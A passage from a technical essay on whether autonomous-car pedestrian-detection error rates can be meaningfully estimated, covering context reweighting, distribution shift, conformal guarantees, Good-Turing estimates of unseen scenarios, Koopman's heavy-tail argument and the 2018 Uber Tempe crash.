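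Reweighting, however, needs an accurate error rate for each context. If the test set had 1,000 encounters and 10% were at night, the night rate of 2% comes from two misses in 100 encounters, and its 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 7%. The reweighted rate of 1.43% could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, even if the mix and the daytime rate were known exactly. Engineers who expect to reweight should therefore include a much larger share of night encounters in the test set than they expect in use.

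The engineers can also publish a rate for each context and leave the frequencies to whoever runs the cars. This suits STPA, because the definition of an unsafe control action already includes its context. But a list of rates doesn't show whether a fleet meets an overall target, and the list can get long. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and street lighting, make 1,024 contexts. The engineers would need about three million encounters without a miss to support a bound of 0.1% in each context.

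A simpler answer is to use the rate in the worst context. The overall rate is an average across contexts, so it can't be higher than the worst one, and the car misses at most 2% of pedestrians whatever the mix of contexts. This is the closest a rate comes to STPA's worst-case reasoning. For a fleet with 10% of its encounters at night, this bound overstates the misses about sevenfold. It also becomes useless if one context is very bad. If the detector misses half of all people lying in the road, the bound is 50%, however rarely people lie in the road.

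The calculation is different when the tests turned up no misses at all. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, extend the rule of three to this case. Let *nᵢ* be the number of tests in context *i*, *qᵢ* the unknown miss rate there and *pᵢ* the context's share of actual use. At 95% confidence, a clean result is compatible with any set of miss rates for which

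$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le 3$$

The contexts share an allowance of 3 expected misses. In the worst case, the whole allowance goes to the context where it does most harm, which is the one with the most use per test. The bound on the overall miss rate is therefore

$$3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

If the tests match actual use, the bound is given by the ordinary rule of three. Suppose a car has had 900 encounters by day and 100 at night without a miss. For a fleet with the same mix, the bound is 0.3%. For the evening fleet, with 70% of its encounters at night, it is 3 × 0.7/100, or 2.1%. To keep the bound at 0.3% for every possible mix, the engineers would need 1,000 clean encounters in each context. Engineers who know nothing about the mix therefore need twice as many tests when there are two contexts and fifty times as many when there are fifty.

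Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, one of which has only 6 tests. The upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1% if the tests match actual use. If the neglected class turns out to make up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. With 300 more tests in that class, the bound falls to about 0.23%. It doesn't return to 0.1%, because the engineers may have underestimated a different class. With 300 more tests in each of the five classes, the original bound holds for any error of up to 10 percentage points in the estimated shares of use. Simulating those 1,500 extra tests takes modest effort, but on real roads, with one encounter per 100 hours, they would take 150,000 hours of driving.

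Spreading the tests out can also help with conventional programs. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, studied a program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings. When he tested it mostly with mid-range readings and then assumed mostly extreme ones in use, the bound on its failure rate rose by a factor of 346. When he tested it with evenly spread readings, none of the profile changes he tried raised the bound by more than about a fifth. His calculation depends on how often each piece of code runs, so it doesn't apply to a neural network, where most of the weights contribute to every answer. The advice to test rare conditions more than their expected frequency would justify still seems sound.

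The company could instead restrict where or when the car may drive. A car that drives only by day misses the pedestrian in 0.1% of encounters. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, expect autonomous vehicles to be easier to assess if they do limited tasks in protected places, like a crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-face mine. But customers can't use a restricted car when they may want it most, and somebody has to enforce the restriction. If delayed trips push 5% of encounters past nightfall, the miss rate nearly doubles, to about 0.2%. A hazard analyst would add "the controller lets the car continue when night falls" to her list of unsafe control actions.

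### People decide when the car drives

The share of encounters that happen at night depends partly on how people choose to use the cars. A taxi company might send its driverless cars out mainly at night because it has trouble finding drivers for those hours. Strigini and Littlewood note that drivers accelerate and change gear differently, so the same car can have a different probability of failure with each driver. They write that for many systems it makes no sense to speak of a single operational profile.

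The average miss rate over all users may not match any user's rate. Suppose half the owners have 10% of their encounters at night and the other half have 90%. If both groups have equally many encounters, the average miss rate is 1.05%, which is the right figure for predicting the total number of misses. But the first group's cars miss 0.29% of pedestrians and the second group's miss 1.81%. Strigini and Littlewood consider an average profile useless for a safety system in a dangerous plant that needs its own licence. It may be just as useless to people who live on a street that the second group uses.

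Deploying the system may also change how people use it. Suppose the engineers halve both miss rates, to 0.05% by day and 1% at night, and owners who used to avoid driving in the dark now feel safe doing it. If the share of encounters at night rises from 10% to 50%, the overall miss rate goes up from 0.29% to about 0.53%, although the detector is better in both contexts. Pedestrians may adapt too, and step out more often in front of cars that they expect to stop. Even the estimate can affect how the cars are used. If a company decides that a miss rate of 0.29% is safe enough to drive more at night, its overall miss rate will rise.

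An attacker would choose the night, so the worst-context rate is a better guide to her chances than the average.

### Where the epistemic version gains and loses

In the braking example, someone who knew nothing about the mix of contexts could still place the miss rate between 0.1% and 2%. If she thought that between 10% and 70% of encounters would be at night, the highest rate in her range would be only about five times the lowest. With a log of 200 encounters, the range would extend less than 10% above or below her estimate. So not knowing the frequencies gives fairly weak support to the epistemic version, the claim that nobody can predict the likelihood, provided that the rates within each context stay the same and don't differ enormously.

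The overall failure rate of a very safe system usually depends heavily on how often rare contexts occur. Suppose a much better detector misses one pedestrian in a million in ordinary conditions but one in 100 in a rare bad context. If the bad context makes up one encounter in 100,000, the overall rate is 1.1 misses per million. If it makes up one in 1,000, the rate is 11 per million. Engineers would need thousands of encounters to tell these two cases apart, and the better the detector gets in ordinary conditions, the more the total depends on the rare ones. Bishop and Povyakalo mention a kind of demand that engineers expect once in a million but that could occur as often as once in 10,000, which might raise the bound a hundredfold. Strigini and Littlewood warn that inaccuracies too small to affect a claim of one failure in 1,000 would seriously compromise a claim of one in a million. The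 epistemic version of the argument is therefore much stronger for the failure rates that aviation regulators ask for than for a car that still relies on its driver.

Last year's logs can't rule out the changes in use that Leveson warns about. But engineers can state a miss rate that depends on the mix of contexts, and have someone monitor that mix. A company could limit night driving to 30% of its cars' encounters, keep count, and take cars off the road at night when they reach the limit. The miss rate would then stay at or below 0.67% without anyone having to predict when customers want to drive.

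## What happens to a measured rate when the inputs change?

The cap on night driving works only if the car keeps missing 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. Engineers measured those rates with one camera in one city. If the company moves the cars elsewhere or fits a cheaper camera, the context is still "night", but the detector gets different images and may miss 4% of the pedestrians in them. Engineers call any such difference between the test and actual use a *distribution shift*.

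### New images and new answers

A shift can change which images the network gets, or it can change which answer is right for a given image.

Suppose the cars move from a warm city to a cold one, where people wear long padded coats. The network gets images unlike those in its test, but what counts as a person hasn't changed. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. It does harm if the network relied on a pattern found only in the old images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a network that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background, and so would presumably do badly on dogs photographed in snow.

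Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's windscreen and leaves the camera pointing a few degrees too far left. A person who appears slightly right of centre in the image is now straight ahead of the car, whereas before the repair a person in that position would have been on the pavement. The image may be just like one from the test set, and the network still answers "clear", but that answer is now wrong and the car doesn't brake. Engineers often call this kind of change *concept drift*.

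### How far the rate can move

Let *D* be the distribution of inputs in the test and *D*′ the distribution in use. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs *A*:

$$d(D, D') = \max_A \,|D(A) - D'(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If the right answers haven't changed, the inputs that the network gets wrong are one such set. Its probability under *D* is the tested error rate, and its probability under *D*′ is the new one. The two rates therefore can't differ by more than the distance:

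$$|\mathrm{err}_D(f) - \mathrm{err}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) quotes this bound and calls it loose. If a detector missed 0.29% of pedestrians in the test and the distance between test and use conditions is only 1%, it could miss up to 1.29% in use, more than four times as many. That would happen if the new conditions replaced 1% of the encounters with ones the detector always gets wrong. For a target of one miss in a million, the distance would have to be about one in a million for the bound to be useful.

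With images, the distance is usually large. A new camera may produce images so different from the old ones that the two distributions hardly overlap, and the bound allows any error rate from 0 to 100%. The true change may be much smaller. When the share of encounters at night rose from 10% to 70%, the distance was about 60% because daytime and night-time images have little in common. The miss rate rose by only 1.14 percentage points.

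The bound doesn't cover the camera that points too far left, because the correct answers for its images have changed. Engineers could extend the bound by measuring the distance between distributions of images and answers together, but they would need to know the new answers.

### What unlabelled images leave open

Cars in a new city can collect millions of unlabelled images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that these images alone cannot determine the new error rate, however many there are. Engineers must also assume something about how the world has changed, and that assumption must be strong enough to determine the probability of each label for each image.

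Suppose that a network answers "pedestrian" whenever an image contains an upright figure. Its test set of 1,000 images has 100 that show pedestrians, 90 upright and 10 crouching, and 900 that show objects that aren't upright. The network misses the 10 crouching pedestrians. In the new city, 180 images in every 1,000 contain an upright figure. There may be twice as many pedestrians, with the same proportion crouching, in which case the network misses 20. Or the proportion of pedestrians among images without an upright figure may still be 10 in 910. There are now 820 such images, so the network would miss about 9. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which number is right. If the right answers may have changed in any way, the number of misses could be anything from 0 to 820.

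Engineers can still make a good estimate of the new error rate. Garg and colleagues use the network's *confidence*, a score it gives with each answer. If the network is wrong on 2% of the test images, they find the confidence level that 2% of the test images fall below. If 6% of the new images fall below the same level, they estimate an error rate of 6%. In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across several kinds of shift. They point out that it can't work for every kind. The network in the misaligned car, for example, would be just as confident as before, so the estimate would stay the same even though the error rate had changed.

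### Drops that researchers have measured

A measured error rate can rise even when researchers try to keep the inputs the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by taking pictures from the original sources and following the original selection instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and chance could explain only about 1 point. The best network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate nearly tripled. A slight difference in selection seems to have caused the drop, because keeping only the easiest pictures restored the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

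Accuracy can drop further when the place changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten examples from real applications. In one, a network that looks for tumours in tissue samples was right 93.2% of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% at another hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the examples for their large drops, so the collection doesn't show how common such drops are.

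More recent work has looked at driving. The usual way of testing on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, uses Boston and Singapore for both training and testing. As *CityGen* (2026) points out, this doesn't test how a system copes with a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a network that plans a car's path on the Boston drives alone, then tested it in three districts of Singapore. The last column shows the results after a method that adjusts the system during use:

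| Place | Collision rate | Collision rate with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The rate in Holland Village is about fifty times the Boston rate, although the Boston figure is too heavily rounded for the ratio to mean much. The rates also differ fivefold within Singapore, so "Singapore" is too broad a description of the conditions. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so both the images and the correct answers changed.

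*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared driving policies trained in one virtual town and tested in four others. Three of them completed on average only 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their drives in the new towns. An analyst who looked only at success rates would have ranked the 5.8% policy last of the three, although its collisions were the gentlest, at about 5 km/h against 11 km/h for the other two.

The clearest evidence about which changes matter comes from robots. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It kept the simulated tasks the same but moved cameras, introduced calibration errors and wore down the gripper pads. The failure rate rose from 6.8% to 23.3% with moderate changes and to 49.1% with severe ones. Training on altered images didn't help with faults that left the images unchanged.

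*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six such models and found that they mostly still worked under new lighting. They succeeded only 58% of the time on average when the camera position changed, and 60% when the robot changed. Moving the camera changes how places in the image correspond to places in the world, as the new windscreen does in the car.

In medicine, a change in the inputs can affect one kind of error but not another. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found lower performance outside the original setting in all of them. In a group of older trauma patients, one network detected about the same share of true cases as before (86% against 85%), but its false alarm rate among patients without the condition rose from 6% to 30%. A pedestrian detector that changed in this way would miss about as many people as before, but the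 car would brake five times as often when no one was there.

A network's inputs can change even when the network stays in the same place. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that updates to breast-scanning machines can alter the images they produce, and that hospitals sometimes can't reverse an update that makes an AI system less effective. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that some models still performed well with new ultrasound software and others did not.

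### Networks that differ only after they leave the test

Two networks can have the same error rate on a test and very different ones elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but have learned different things. For example, two pedestrian detectors might both be excellent on the test images, one because it recognizes people's shapes and the other because it recognizes the pavements they usually stand on, and engineers would have no reason to prefer either based on the test.

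D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Its accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In a more realistic experiment, they trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease, changing only the random starting weights at the last stage of training. The versions disagreed more about images from a type of camera absent from the training data than about the standard test images.

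Miller and colleagues found an even wider spread among networks trained on the tumour images from *WILDS*. Of the networks that were right 95% of the time at the original hospitals, some were just as accurate at the new hospital, while others were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin. The random numbers used in training can't fully explain the spread, because it remained after the results for each type of network were averaged over ten training runs.

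A car manufacturer that retrains its detector therefore has to test it again in the cold city, even if the old and new versions have identical scores on the test set.

### Rates that held and drops that researchers predicted

Some rates barely change when the inputs do. Koh and colleagues left a driving example out of *WILDS* because the networks' accuracy barely dropped. The networks were trained on pictures from New York to detect which of nine kinds of object, including pedestrians, appeared in a picture. They were right 87.9% of the time in New York and 86.9% in California. In a separate test on pictures taken outside daytime hours, they did slightly better than on a mixture. Koh and colleagues caution that drawing an accurate box around a car at night is probably harder than detecting its tail lights, and a car has to locate objects in order to brake for them.

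The best example from actual use is a Google system that screens patients in India for eye disease caused by diabetes. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened. The system had found 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It had graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate. However, this is one successful system. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several algorithms for the same disease in India, and the share of cases they found ranged from 59.7% to 97.7%.

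Designers can also prepare a system for a change they expect. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that, in simulation, moving the cameras lowered one robot policy's success rate by 16 percentage points, but lowered the rate of the paper's own policy, built to cope with different camera positions, by only 0.8 points. Results on real robots have been mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also trained a policy to tolerate new camera positions. With a camera position not used in training, that policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at a task with a headphone stand. Even 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

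Drops can be predictable too. Recht and colleagues found that networks kept nearly the same ranking on the new pictures, and that a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy. For CIFAR-10 it was

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

For a network with an old accuracy of 93.5%, the line gives 85.3%, and the measured accuracy was 85.2%. Recht and colleagues had used that network to fit the line, so this isn't an independent prediction. But Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 networks in all, later found similarly tight relations, after rescaling the accuracies, for several other shifts, including satellite pictures from later years.

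An engineer can use such a line to predict how well a new network will do in a known environment, but only after somebody has tested other networks there on labelled images. Results on the tumour images didn't follow a line, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found that a robot model's rank on ordinary tasks poorly predicted how well it handled changes.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to predict a robot's failures without running the robot in the new conditions. It edits images to show a change and measures how unusual the edited images are for the robot's policy. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would hurt performance much more than a person in the background. This counts against the claim that the effects of a shift can't be predicted at all, but the method only covers changes that someone has thought to test.

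### What monitors and conformal methods guarantee

Engineers can try to detect a shift that they can't predict. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method borrowed from factories, in which a hospital tracks a system's inputs, the correct answers and the relation between them, and investigates when any of these leaves its normal range.

Such a monitor can guarantee a low rate of false alarms. If each daily check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the engineers will investigate three or four false alarms a year. Even this guarantee assumes that the monitor's designers know how much ordinary days vary and how one day depends on the last, because a week of fog can set off several alarms in a row.

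A monitor is not guaranteed to catch a harmful change. One that checks only images may raise an alarm over new coats that the detector handles well, and may miss a shift that changes only which answers are correct. One that checks errors works only if the errors are identified. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's breast-screening system, used 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. When the researchers later ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found a shift and had to recalibrate the threshold at which it flags a scan.

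A car's records may not show that it failed to detect a pedestrian. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, after which the records show that the car kept the required distance of 2 metres. He follows Leveson in treating safety as continuous control, and wants organizations to count such near misses as warnings.

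Even with perfect records, engineers would be slow to detect a change. At a miss rate of 0.29%, they expect about 3 misses in 1,000 encounters. If they investigate whenever they see 7 or more, they will have a false alarm about 3% of the time and will notice a doubled miss rate only about 36% of the time. At one encounter per 100 hours, each check takes 100,000 hours of driving.

*Conformal methods* use recent examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose engineers record the scores a detector gave in 999 encounters with pedestrians, and set the car to brake whenever a score is at least as high as the tenth lowest of these. If the next pedestrian is no different from the others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The car misses her only if her score is among the lowest ten, so the probability of a miss is at most 1%. This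 works for any detector, but a car with a bad one will often brake when no pedestrian is there.

The guarantee requires the 1,000 encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. A new city or camera breaks this assumption. The 1% is also an average over contexts. If a tenth of the encounters happen at night, the car could miss 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 9.1% at night and still meet the guarantee.

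Statisticians have extended the method to some shifts. If only the images have changed, and engineers know how much more or less common each kind of image has become, they can weight the old encounters to match. Another version lowers the threshold after every miss and raises it slightly after every success. In the long run its miss rate settles at the chosen level, however conditions change. But this version requires every miss to be reported, and it can miss many pedestrians in the weeks after a change, before the average recovers.

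### A rate for one network in one place

Recht and colleagues provide the best evidence here for the conceptual version of the no-probability position. They repeated a documented procedure and got error rates more than 10 percentage points higher on ImageNet. But they could largely identify the cause of the difference, and it affected hundreds of networks in a regular way. This suggests that the written procedure left out something that mattered, not that there was no rate to measure.

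The driving network had different collision rates on the Boston drives and in Holland Village. Neither is its "real" rate, because an error rate depends on both the network and its environment, as Littlewood argued for ordinary programs. The environment includes the camera, its mounting angle and its software version.

Distribution shift supports the epistemic version of the argument much more strongly. Before a car has driven in a new city, engineers have no general way to turn its old miss rate into a new one, and the measured declines in performance range from almost none to a fiftyfold increase in collisions. Once the car is in the new city, engineers can measure its miss rate again. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a miss would support a claim that the car misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. A hundred cars with safety drivers, each on the road for ten hours a day, would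 have that many encounters in a month. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in a million encounters, the same cars would need about 800 years, and the city and the cameras would change in that time.

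## Can an error rate cover situations that nobody listed?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed her label several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

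The software did not predict that the pedestrian would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to avoid the collision with the amount of braking Uber allowed. It then held back the brakes for another second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The test driver was supposed to intervene but was looking down until about a second before the impact.

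Part of the problem was that the software's design, as the NTSB writes, did not account for jaywalkers. The software gave most objects a likely goal, which for a vehicle was usually to continue along its lane, but it gave none to pedestrians away from crossings. It could still infer from such a pedestrian's movements that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as one.

People at Uber did know about jaywalkers. Test drivers were trained to watch for them and told the investigators that they met them routinely. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in one day in June 2018, although a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. Ten years of crash records listed no pedestrian killed or injured there, so an estimate based on past crashes would have been zero.

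### A list of cases or a sample of traffic

Suppose Uber's engineers had tested the car on 10,000 pedestrians at crossings, and it had braked for all of them. By the rule of three, they could have claimed a miss rate below 0.03% at crossings. The miss rate for jaywalkers could still have been anything up to 100%, and another million tests at crossings would not have changed that.

A random sample of everyone the cars met in Tempe would have included jaywalkers whether or not anybody had listed them, and each one a car failed to brake for would have raised the miss rate. An error rate can therefore cover situations that nobody listed, as long as the sample comes from actual use and somebody notices the failures.

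An error rate covers unlisted situations only as part of an average, and only if they are common enough to turn up in the sample. A sample of 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of missing a situation that makes up one encounter in 100,000. The car could fail in that situation every time and still show no errors in the sample.

Engineers who test driverless cars often work from a catalogue of driving scenarios instead of a random sample, because they can repeat scenarios in a simulator. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes two ways a catalogue can be incomplete. The recorded driving may lack something that happens on the road, or the catalogue may leave out something the recordings contain. A catalogue can score well on coverage and still have a gap of the second kind. Uber had a similar problem, because its drivers kept meeting people whom the design left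 out.

### Types that have turned up only once

Engineers can estimate how much of the traffic a catalogue leaves out. Suppose they record 10,000 encounters in ordinary driving and sort them into types, such as "adult at a crossing by day" or "person pushing a bicycle at night". Some types appear hundreds of times, and 50 appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen:

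$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

Here *n* is the number of encounters and *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove one encounter from the record and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It doesn't for the 50 encounters whose type was seen only once, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. The next encounter therefore has about a 50 in 10,000 chance of being new.

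The algebra agrees. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is, on average over possible records,

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

and the average value of *f*₁/*n* is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two differ only by one encounter, which hardly matters when *n* is large. Chance still affects the count of one-offs. If another 25 types had appeared exactly twice, the usual 95% interval for the probability of a new type would run from about 0.3% to 0.7%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves a limit on the error that holds for any distribution of types. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points, which is small if a fifth of the traffic is new but exceeds the probability being estimated if only 0.5% is.

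Suppose the braking car's miss rate of 0.29% came from tests on a catalogue of the types already seen. If the car misses half the pedestrians in encounters of new types, its overall miss rate is

$$0.995 \times 0.29\% + 0.005 \times 50\% \approx 0.54\%$$

The unlisted types nearly double the rate, although they make up only one encounter in 200. The 50% is a guess, because nobody can test the car on types that nobody has seen. But even without the guess, the overall rate must lie between 0.29%, if the car misses nobody in the new encounters, and 0.79%, if it misses everybody. (If the engineers had instead measured the 0.29% on a random sample of traffic, it would already include an allowance for rare types, and they shouldn't add another.)

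Software testers use the same estimate. *STADS* (2018) applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a computer bombards a program with automatically generated inputs. The "species" might be the different paths that the inputs take through the code, and the chance that the next input takes a new path measures the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error so far, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. But a tester chooses how to generate the inputs and can produce millions of them, while a car company controls neither which pedestrians its cars meet nor how many.

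### What the estimate depends on

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. A single street race might produce 200 encounters with runners in the road. "Runner in the road" would then count as a common type, although the car met it on only one day, and the engineers would underestimate how much they hadn't seen. They could reduce this problem by counting each event, such as the race, as one encounter, but they could do less about changes in the distribution, such as new electric scooters coming on sale next year.

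The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the encounters, even when the data are the same. If they put all the encounters into one type called "pedestrian", there are no one-offs, and the estimated chance of something new is zero. The estimate rises to 100% if they sort so finely that each encounter gets its own type, because every encounter is then a one-off.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how much this choice matters for wearable devices that recognize what the wearer is doing. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding how vigorous the movement was gave 78. The share of recordings in thinly covered types rose each time. In another set of recordings, sorted more finely still, about 95% belonged to types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for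 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

The match between the two figures is weak evidence for that, because a coarser sorting would have lowered either one. The 95% also doesn't estimate what the data left out. For these results, Pal and colleagues used each type's share of the recorded examples as its probability, so a type that nobody recorded has a probability of zero.

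Ideally, the engineers would sort situations finely enough that if a car can handle one member of a type, it can handle them all. But they may not learn which differences affect a network's performance until it fails. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks. Engineers who sorted pedestrians by posture and lighting would have put a man in a yellow raincoat in a type the car had encountered many times.

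The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The unseen 0.5% might consist mostly of people in odd hats, or of children on sledges. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by the harm an error would do, and in an illustration they give falls five times the weight of walking. But nobody can weight a type that hasn't been named, so weights don't help with unseen types.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

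Good-Turing gives the total probability of the unseen types but not how many there are. A total of 0.5% could be 50 types that each make up one encounter in 10,000, or 5,000 types that each make up one in a million. The engineers would probably meet all 50 within about 70,000 more encounters and could deal with each in turn, but meeting all 5,000 would take millions of encounters.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that real traffic may be like the second case. Statisticians call this a *heavy tail*, in which each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many of them that together they matter. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a test of a billion miles. The first four rows of this table follow from his example, and the last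 applies Good-Turing to it:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | all, about 10 times each | about 1%, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | far more than a million | 1.01 million |
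| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | almost zero | about 99% |

If there are 100,000 kinds, engineers can fix nearly a thousand faults and make the car only 1% better. Koopman concludes that a company can't make such a car safe by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on.

His example supports a narrower conclusion than the epistemic version of the no-probability position. After a billion miles and about 1,000 surprises, the engineers know the rate of surprises to within about 6% in both columns, but they can't bring it down in the second. They also can't tell early on which column applies. After 10 million miles, they would have seen about ten surprises in either case, probably no two of the same kind.

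The figure of 100,000 is an illustration, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on one of his slides. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of the argument, says only that such a distribution could make the drive-and-fix approach impossible. Koopman is more confident in his more recent essay. He thinks catching enough of the rare events is at least a decade away, if anyone can do it at all.

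One of his reasons is that ordinary things can combine in new ways. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if somebody is leaning on the pole. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not that combination. A thousand ordinary things make about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three. The tail could therefore be large, but most of these combinations don't change what a driver should do, so we can't tell its actual size from these counts.

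Koopman also doubts that more training always fixes a known fault, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. But he defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in training, and says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, no mistake could count as evidence against his view. To test for a heavy tail, engineers would have to classify surprises by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the car failed.

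### Recognizing the unfamiliar

A car might be able to handle a situation it has never met if it could recognize that the situation was new and slow down. Researchers have worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs for more than ten years. Dietterich credits recent networks with major improvements, but says that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

A useful monitor must accept nearly all familiar images, say 99% of them, without raising an alarm, or the car would hardly move. If every image of some new situation happens to be one the monitor accepts, it will never raise an alarm for that situation. Only a monitor that raised an alarm for every image could rule this out.

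The National Academies explain how a monitor can miss a new kind of object. The monitor compares the network's internal representation of the object with its representations of known ones, but a network learns to represent only what its training task required. Suppose the network never needed the colour of a roof light to tell vans from cars and lorries. It may then represent an ambulance with its lights flashing as an ordinary van, in which case the monitor would not flag the ambulance as new, although a person would recognise that it was.

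Suppose a monitor flags 90% of encounters of new types and 1% of familiar ones. In 10,000 encounters, 50 of them new, it flags 45 new ones and about 100 familiar ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. If the car handles every flagged encounter safely but still misses half the pedestrians in the new encounters that the monitor doesn't flag, the overall miss rate falls from 0.54% to about 0.31%. But engineers need examples of new situations to measure the 90%, and somebody has to choose those examples. Pal and colleagues note that many tests of such monitors use outliers that researchers collected in advance. A detection rate measured this way applies to the kinds of novelty that the researchers thought of.

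The car also needs time to react. Driverless taxis can request help from a remote human assistant, and Koopman considers these assistants essential to safety. But he warns that networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the taxi may not request help, and that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. In the Tempe crash, only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact.

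In those seconds the software kept changing its classification of the woman, which was arguably a sign of trouble. A monitor could have slowed the vehicle in response. It would have had to be good at distinguishing these changes from the ones that ordinarily occur with harmless objects, and engineers would need error rates to know whether it was.

### Unknown scenarios in the car industry's standards

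ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers are supposed to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and keep the set of unknown hazardous ones as small as possible.

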